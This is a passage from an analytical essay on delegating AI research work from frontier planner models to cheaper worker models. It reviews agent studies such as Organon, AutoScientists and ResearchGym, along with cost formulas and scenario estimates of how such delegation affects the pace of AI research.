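The case study in *AgentJet* also shows how a well-run set of experiments can end in a weak conclusion. A researcher asked what the smallest batch size was that still trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B efficiently on competition mathematics, and whether limiting the length of its answers changed that minimum. The leader planned three stages and wrote down in advance how each pattern of results would affect the next step. When one run stopped halfway, nobody had to step in. The worker saved a partial record, the leader ordered a clean rerun, and the final account included both.

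The leader concluded that, at the middle length limit, 16 was the smallest batch size that was both stable and high-performing. Each setting had essentially one complete run. On 30 validation problems with four attempts at each, the final scores were 51.7% for a batch size of 8 and 53.3% for 16, a difference of two answers out of 120. Before any training, the same model's scores had ranged from 38.3% to 48.3% across the four runs of the first stage. The leader also called a batch size of 1 unstable because its scores varied by 4.47 points between checks, but called 8 stable at 4.18 points.

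The finding about answer length is stronger. At a batch size of 16, the score rose from 35.0% to 53.3% and then 60.0% as the answer limit increased from 8,000 to 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. Some of that gain may come from the model finishing more of its test answers rather than from better training. A frontier planner should have scheduled repeat runs at batch sizes 8 and 16 before recommending either. Fu and colleagues don't say which model led this study, so the weakness can't be attributed to a cheap lead model.

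The more changes an agent tries, the more likely it is to mistake noise for improvement. If it tries 100 changes that have no effect, and runs vary by 0.004 as in the schedule project, the luckiest change will look about 0.010 better than the true average. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will keep lucky results along with real gains. The schedule project addresses this problem on a small scale by using new seeds for the final runs, so the luck that made one peak look best in the search doesn't carry over.

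Research agents have used several safeguards. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system, AutoScientists, that repeats an experiment with a second seed when the gain is small enough to be noise. The system also developed one of its discoveries, a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, on a single dataset, then froze it and tested it on all 217 datasets of a standard benchmark. The average rank correlation with measured effects rose from 0.657 to 0.700, but the average squared error also rose slightly, from 0.605 to 0.611, because the agents had worked only on the ranking.

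A planner can also discover measurement noise on its own. In *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent searched for faster GPU programs and measured one at 3.29 times the speed of the standard version. Four repeat measurements of the same program gave speedups of 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15. From then on, the agent ranked programs by the average of several measurements.

### Trying a different model for selected workers

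Organon also offers some evidence about choosing worker models during a project. It has one planner, which keeps the full search history and can rewrite its own methods between batches. Workers write candidate programs but can't run them. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 21 tasks, including programming contests, GPU programs and mathematical constructions, with 100 candidates per task. The planner and workers all used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by default.

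In three of the 21 runs, the planner gave some roles to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which its list of available models described as suited to difficult reasoning.

| Task | Candidates from V4-Pro | What happened | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problem AHC016 | 10 | Scores in the same range as before, but a batch took 45 minutes instead of 20 | Dropped V4-Pro |
| Third-order autocorrelation, a mathematical problem | 25 | One of them became the final best result | Kept V4-Pro to the end |
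| Contest problem AHC046 | 3 | One set the final record and one didn't compile | Returned to the default for the last four candidates |

The planner tried V4-Pro as a stronger model, but Ahmed and colleagues note that it ranks below V4.1-Flash in independent evaluations. The first result shows that a planner can misjudge its workers if it relies on a catalog description, and that a trial of ten candidates can correct the mistake, rather than providing evidence that stronger workers don't help.

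The success on the autocorrelation problem is just as hard to interpret. V4-Pro produced a quarter of the candidates, so it had roughly a one-in-four chance of producing the best one even if the choice of model made no difference. The winning worker also built on a program by the default model. Earlier in the run, 41 attempts had passed without a record until the planner started giving workers the code of other strong candidates. Better briefs may therefore have contributed more than V4-Pro did. Each task had a single run, and Ahmed and colleagues say their analysis can't separate the effects of individual changes.

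The planner's records are still a useful example for a research group. The planner compared each change with the candidate it came from, noted how long the worker took, and reversed decisions that didn't help. In this way, it found that on one contest problem, edits of 20 to 140 lines improved a program in 24 of 61 attempts, while larger edits did so in 1 of 11. A group could keep a table of worker, type of task, acceptance rate and cost across its projects.

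Organon's planner also made mistakes that showed up only in its own records. In one run, its rule for keeping promising programs was reversed and kept the five weakest. In another, its check for harmful changes never triggered because it counted unfinished solutions as finished. On one GPU task, seven of the first eight programs failed because the official test recognized a required line only if it was not indented. One of those programs was more than 12 times as fast as the standard version once the line was moved, so a planner that relied on the test would have had its workers abandon a good approach.

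### What the structure of a team changes

The schedule project addresses one narrow question, so it needs few ideas and only two or three workers. Finding the best possible schedule would instead require the agents to keep proposing changes. Several studies of such open-ended searches use Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In its basic form, a single agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes, keeps the change if the validation loss falls, and starts again.

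Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, compared three ways of organizing this loop on one GPU:

- A single agent proposed and tested one change per round.
- Three workers each tested a change separately, and a coordinator tried to merge the changes that helped.
- Three specialists, for architecture, optimization and efficiency, took turns editing one script before the system trained it.

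With five-minute training runs, the separate workers found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists found three. The single agent improved early and then stalled. The separate workers had the fewest crashes, but their ideas were narrow. They spent many rounds shrinking the same part of the network, from four times the model's width to three quarters of it. The specialists made more varied changes, such as altering the attention pattern and the learning-rate schedule together, but their shared script broke more often.

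The comparison favors the separate workers because they could train up to four candidates per round, while the single agent could train one. All three systems kept a change after any drop in loss, however small, on a fixed seed. The coordinator used GLM-4.7 while its workers used GLM-4.6V, so the study changed the structure and the mix of models at the same time.

AutoScientists has no planner. Three analysts propose experiments, and six other agents run them. The agents post ideas and results on a shared forum, criticize each other's proposals before using GPU time, form teams around promising directions, and keep a list of approaches that failed. They all use Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gao and colleagues found that AutoScientists reached a given loss on the Autoresearch task after 34 experiments, while a single agent with the same model needed 65.

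The team's advantage was clearer once the easy improvements had been made. Starting from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, the team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730 bits per byte of text. The single agent had the same list of failed approaches but found no improvements in 100 experiments. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. One of the team's seven was a recalibration of the starting model's score to account for noise, so at most six came from changes to the training program.

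Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The loss after the first search was 0.9777 with the full team, 0.9814 when agents couldn't comment on each other's work, and 0.9833 when each agent worked alone. The search started from 0.998, so agents working alone still achieved nearly three quarters of the full team's gain. On the protein task, over three runs each, the team averaged a correlation of 0.838 and the single agent averaged 0.809.

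These comparisons give both sides the same number of experiments, but the team used more tokens. The extra tokens can be worth buying when an experiment costs $50, since preventing one bad run saves enough to pay for a lot of discussion. They are harder to justify for five-minute runs that cost about 20 cents each. It would also be natural to use differently priced models for the analysts and the agents that run experiments, but Gao and colleagues didn't test that.

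Running more workers at once also has limits. In one Organon run with eight workers at once, four independently made the same change, and all four made the program worse. The planner then ran only three at a time and wrote each brief just before starting the worker, so later workers could learn from earlier results. In AutoScientists, four GPUs made each experiment only 2.18 times as fast on average, because the agents' reasoning took as long as before.

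### Judgment can fail even in a frontier model

The searches with Organon, AutoScientists and Autoresearch each had a number to improve. In that respect, they are more like coding tasks with tests than like the schedule project, where the group has to decide whether a difference is real and whether it matters. Agents have done worse when they had to do more of the research themselves.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that had won recognition at major AI conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. An agent received the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used as baselines, and had 12 to 24 hours on one GPU to develop its own method that beat those baselines. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the 39 subtasks on average. In the one successful run, it also beat the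 published method.

Some of the failures that Garikaparthi and colleagues list concern project management. The agent was impatient, used its time badly, struggled to coordinate parallel experiments and ran out of context. Splitting the work between a planner and workers could help with these, since the workers would keep logs and failed attempts out of the planner's context, and a script could watch the jobs. The agent was also overconfident in weak hypotheses. Cheaper workers can't fix that, because a planner with the same weakness would use them to pursue its weak hypothesis. Agents with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between occasional success and reliable work. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

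In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run of one case study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

A strong model could complete a project and still reach a result that experts on the question would not accept. Keeping the design and the conclusion with the frontier model therefore protects a project from the worker's poor judgment but not from the planner's. Adding a second frontier model as a reviewer may not help much if the two share the same blind spots.

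Two cases are little evidence, since both would fail a quarter of the time even if experts accepted half of all such results. The original authors also knew their subject unusually well and may have compared the agents' work with their own answers. But a research result has to convince readers like them, and no automatic test replaced their judgment.

In the schedule project, the researcher should therefore approve the design before the group spends $80 and read the evidence before anyone changes the schedule. The planner can make this quick by providing the original plan, a plot of the learning rates actually used, a list of every run and the strongest reason to doubt the result. The gap is 0.005, but the interval reaches 0.011, just past the plan's threshold of 0.01, so the result doesn't completely settle the matter. A model can calculate the options, but whether to stop there or pay for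 more seeds depends on what the group intends to do next and how much a small gain would be worth in its larger models.

### A comparison that these studies don't make

None of these studies varies the planner and worker models separately on AI research tasks. The experiments that vary them separately, such as Samway and colleagues' work on ProgramBench, use software tasks, where a hidden test determines whether the output is correct. Their savings and ranking of stages are reasonable starting points for a research project, but they are not results about research.

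Such a comparison would need two planners and two worker models, tested in all four combinations. With ResearchGym's five tasks and three runs per task, that makes 60 runs. The benchmark budgets $10 to $20 and 12 to 24 hours per run, so the models would cost $600 to $1,200 in total and the GPUs perhaps $1,800 to $3,600. Counting successes would barely distinguish the planner-worker pairs if most runs failed, as they did with GPT-5. The benchmark also measures each result as a fraction of the published method's score, which would distinguish them better. Testing judgment as well would require researchers to decide whether they accept each conclusion without knowing which models did the work.

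## Estimating the share of AI research labor that cheaper models can do

Any estimate of how much research work cheap models can take over rests on assumptions until someone tests different planners and workers on research tasks. Such estimates are also hard to compare, because "90% delegated" can mean very different amounts of work.

### What "90% delegated" can mean

The *delegable share* is the fraction of work that cheaper models can do without lowering the quality of the final result. Its size depends on whether one counts steps or cost. Suppose the model work in a small research project takes 20 steps and would cost $16 if a frontier model did all of it. A planner delegates 18 steps to cheap workers and keeps the other two, designing the experiment and drawing the conclusion, which take long reasoning and cost $6.40. The 18 delegated steps, including their checks and repairs, now cost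 a tenth of what they would have cost with the frontier model.

| Unit | Delegated share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90% | 18 of the 20 steps |
| Tokens | 95% | Workers read most of the code and logs, and use more tokens than the frontier model would |
| Working time | 75% | Workers run for 9 of the project's 12 hours, some of it spent waiting for a GPU |
| Frontier cost | 60% | The 18 steps would have cost $9.60 of the $16 |
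| New bill | 13% | The 18 steps now cost $0.96 of $7.36 |
| Research value | No clear figure | If the design is wrong, the other steps are worth nothing |

The project is invented, but the workers' share also depends on the unit of measurement in real projects. In Cursor's cheapest SQLite build, the workers used at least 69% of the tokens but accounted for 31% of the cost.

Time is an especially poor unit because agents are often idle. An October 2026 report on work at Anthropic found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person (Business Today, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*). The same report puts agents' working hours at six times those of employees (NDTV, *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*). If those hours include the waiting, agents actively work only about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee works.

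Research value is the hardest to divide. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. A robot that picks 90% of the apples may still leave the ones that took a person most of the day to pick.

### The gain in work per inference dollar

Delegable work is best measured as a share of frontier cost, because the saving depends on that share. Let *f* be the share of the total cost that delegable steps would account for if the frontier model did the whole job. Let *r* be the cost of the delegated steps with cheap workers, divided by their cost with the frontier model. The cost with cheap workers includes the worker's tokens, briefs, reports, checks and redone work, which the earlier formula for relative cost listed separately.

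The relative cost of the job is then 1 − *f* + *f* · *r*, so the same money buys

1 / (1 − *f* + *f* · *r*)

times as much work.

| Delegable share *f* | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 | Free workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 10 |

The last column shows the ceiling, 1/(1 − *f*). If the frontier model has to keep half of the work, no worker can more than double the output, however cheap it is. The relative cost *r* sets a second ceiling of 1/*r*. With *r* at 0.25, even delegating 99% of the work multiplies output by only 3.9.

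An *r* of 0.1 is optimistic. Adding the worker's fee to the earlier estimate for briefing and repairs gives an *r* of about 0.24 for Delegent's coding runs. In research, *r* could easily be higher, since checking a worker's result can require another training run.

### Experiments limit the gain

A research budget also pays for people and the computing used in experiments. Suppose *inference*, which means running trained models such as planners and workers, takes 20% of the budget. With *f* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.1, the same model work would cost 3.8% of the budget, which frees about 16%. A group that spent the freed money on more research of the same kind would do 1.19 times as much research in total. Even if inference were free, the group would do only 1.25 times as much.

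If *i* is inference's share of the budget, delegation frees *i* · *f* · (1 − *r*) of the total. This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing in which the parts of a process that haven't gotten faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Anthropic says it ran into this limit when human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

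The 20% is an assumption. In the schedule project, model work cost $16 of the $96 spent, or 17%, excluding the researcher's salary. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no data on inference's share of AI companies' research spending. They cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A 100-fold increase means the share started at 1% or less, but it could now be either small or large.

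OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, those figures amount to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than its API prices, but inference for heavy users may already cost as much as a salary.

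### The case for a large share

Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that small models can handle most of the requests agents send to a language model. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The argument for small models is partly that most requests agents make are narrow, repetitive and require an answer in a fixed format, so a large model's general ability goes largely unused. It also holds that small models have become good enough for such requests. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on tests of common sense and code generation while running about 15 times as fast. Serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. An agent's logs can also supply the 10,000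 to 100,000 examples that a small model typically needs to specialize in a task.

Belcak and colleagues estimate the share of requests that small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer from screenshots. They based these figures on what each agent uses its model for, and didn't run the agents with small models. The figures are also shares of requests rather than of cost. If the replaceable requests cost half as much as the others on average, 60% of requests would account for 43% of the cost. With *r* at 0.1, the gain would be 1.6.

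Cheap worker models have improved since 2025, and a planner can also use workers too large to run on a consumer device, though Delegent achieved its saving on coding tasks with a worker small enough to run on a laptop.

The work that researchers give to agents also looks fairly suitable for cheaper models. OpenAI sorted the tokens from its research organization's coding agents by type of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. That share is small partly because people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Some of the coding also includes design decisions that a planner should keep.

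The tasks that cheaper models can do also change as models improve. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success on it in 2024 to saturating the benchmark 15 months later. Cheaper models tend to catch up with earlier frontier models, so the delegable share of any fixed list of tasks should rise. The delegable share of a lab's actual spending may not rise, because researchers give each new frontier model harder work.

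### Judgment, integration and supervision

Belcak and colleagues expect their small models to have trouble with system architecture, adaptive planning and debugging, at least without further training. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, also makes small models the default and reserves large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning across several facts, safety-critical judgment and synthesizing long texts. Those cases include much of the work of designing experiments and interpreting results. Small models could therefore answer most of a research agent's requests and still contribute little to the decisions that determine its value.

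The main disagreement is about whether research problems split into easy parts. Critics argue that large models understand language and the world better, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that agents already break problems into subtasks so simple that broad understanding adds little. That is plausible for filling in a form or labelling model outputs. In research, deciding how to split the problem is often the hard part, and the frontier model has to do it. Training a specialized model also makes more sense for an evaluation that runs thousands of times than for a one-time diagnosis of why a loss is rising.

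Nor does doing the engineering settle the matter, as the rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' case studies showed.

Integration adds a further difficulty because, as OpenAI points out, a failure at any step of research can hold up the whole process. Suppose each of a project's six stages succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The whole project then succeeds 89% of the time. If delegation lowered the success rate of four stages to 95%, the project's success rate would fall to 78%. A group would struggle to notice a three-point drop at any one stage, but the combined loss could outweigh the saving on tokens.

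More workers can also require more supervision. Business Today reports that the share of interactive sessions at Anthropic spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer quoted by NDTV described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." A frontier planner could answer many of those requests itself, but the cost of its answers belongs in *r*.

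### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic's published R&D Automation Index directly measures automation in the company's own research. It rates tasks on a scale devised by the research organization Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of work under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

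*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks found in July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the ratings. Claude therefore judged its own contribution, and an independent rater might give different ratings.

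OpenAI used a model to classify coding-agent tasks by outcome and by how long they would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much open-ended research.

Both companies compare AI with people, so neither figure measures how much of frontier models' work cheaper models could do. If Anthropic moved all of its research from Fable to Haiku with no loss of quality, it would spend much less, but the index would stay at 26%. The index would also be 26% if only Fable could do the work. OpenAI's intervention rate doesn't show whether a cheaper model with a frontier planner would have needed more or less help from people.

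The figures can still help researchers choose what to test. Work that Claude already leads comes with a prompt and a finished result, so researchers could give the same tasks to cheap workers and compare the results. OpenAI's data suggest that a planner shouldn't give a cheap worker a whole day-long task, since agents often need steering on such tasks even when they succeed.

### What cheaper workers would mean for the pace of AI research

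Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or computing. In the simplified version that they fill in with data, the answer depends on the product of three numbers:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has grown at about the same rate, so this number is 1.
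2. **The effect of better models on research effort.** This is the proportional rise in effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
3. **The effect of better algorithms on models.** Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so each point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%. They assume that Claude had almost no effect on productivity in early 2025 and that Anthropic's staff accurately reported a fourfold gain in 2026, after the index had risen 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect is growing.

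In this model, cheap workers would mainly give a lab a one-time increase in how much inference it can afford. With a return to research of 1, the 19% gain in research from the earlier example would eventually leave algorithmic efficiency 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples each year, that is a lead of about two months. If better models also speed up research at the estimated 9% per point, the lead grows to between four and five months. This would be valuable to a lab, but it wouldn't make progress accelerate indefinitely.

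For that, cheap workers would have to increase how much each point on the index adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that this amount equals inference's share of research spending times a factor, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3 based on older studies. With a 20% share, each point would add only 3–6%. Inference would have to take at least half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold.

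Delegation could raise or lower inference's share of the budget. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of model work, the 5.3-fold gain would shrink that share from 20% to less than 5%, and the feedback would weaken. If more model work can replace some experiments, for instance by screening out bad ideas, labs might buy so much cheap inference that its share rises. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well labor and experiments substitute for each other in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

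The gain may also be confined to certain kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making inference more efficient, and less with new architectures. Cheap worker models suit the same kind of work. Some of this work has limited room for improvement. For example, a GPU program that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed can only become twice as fast. Once those gains ran out, progress would slow again unless AI also helped with other kinds of research.

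In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors list shortages of data, computing and experiments among the possible limits. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR has since studied Anthropic's rate of progress directly. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that by October 2026, the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use in research and development, mostly as an assistant to people. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This gap would be expected if other limits kept faster individual work from speeding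 up the company's progress as much, though people may also overestimate their own gains.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. The reported results also don't separate the contributions of cheap and expensive models.

### Low, middle and high scenarios

The scenarios below combine the share of work that can be delegated, the relative cost of that work, and inference's share of the budget. They describe a group that now uses a frontier model for all its model work.

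| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Measurement that would replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegable share of frontier cost, *f* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Repeat finished projects with cheap workers, and add up the frontier cost of the steps that reviewers can't tell were delegated |
| Relative cost of delegated steps, *r* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | The full bill for workers, briefs, checks and repairs, including repeated training runs, divided by the frontier model's bill for the same steps |
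| Inference's share of the research budget, *i* | 10% | 20% | 40% | Accounts that separate inference from salaries, experiments and final training runs |
| Change in the share of conclusions that hold up | None | None | None | Blind review and replication of results from both set-ups |
| Extra supervision by people | None | None | None | Hours of human work per accepted result |
| Use of the freed money | Same mix of research | Same mix of research | Same mix of research | Trials that give teams different amounts of AI labor and experiment compute |
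| **Work per inference dollar** | **1.2 times** | **1.6 times** | **5.3 times** | |
| **Research budget freed** | **1.5%** | **7.5%** | **32%** | |
| **Research per total dollar** | **1.02 times** | **1.08 times** | **1.48 times** | |

The low value of *f* is similar to Delegent's result with Claude Opus 5.5, where spending on Opus itself fell by 31%. The middle values of *f* and *r* come from Delegent's runs with GPT-6.1-Sol, where subagents accounted for 53% of the original cost. Both results are from coding. The high value of *f* is well above Belcak and colleagues' largest estimate, 70% of requests, so no measurement so far supports it for research. The values of *i* in all three columns are guesses.

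The middle scenario is the most reasonable starting point for a group whose projects involve a lot of code. The low scenario is more reasonable for a group with expensive checks or little routine work.

Inference's share of the budget matters more than the debate over delegation suggests. In the middle scenario, raising the delegable share from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase research per dollar from 1.08 to 1.16 times the baseline. Doubling inference's share of the budget from 20% to 40% would instead increase it to 1.18 times. A lab could publish inference's share of its budget without revealing anything about how its models work.

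The last assumption in the table also matters a good deal in the high scenario. If work by cheap models could partly replace experiments, as a standard economic model with fixed spending shares assumes, research per dollar would rise to 1.94 times its original level instead of 1.48 times. In the middle scenario, it would rise to only 1.10 times.

Small losses in quality could cancel the smaller gains from delegation. In the middle scenario, the gain would disappear if delegation reduced the number of sound conclusions by 7.5%, for example from 80 in 100 projects to 74. In the low scenario, a drop from 80 to 79 would nearly eliminate the gain. Detecting differences of that size would take hundreds of projects, so a group that expects a small saving has little reason to delegate work it can't check cheaply.
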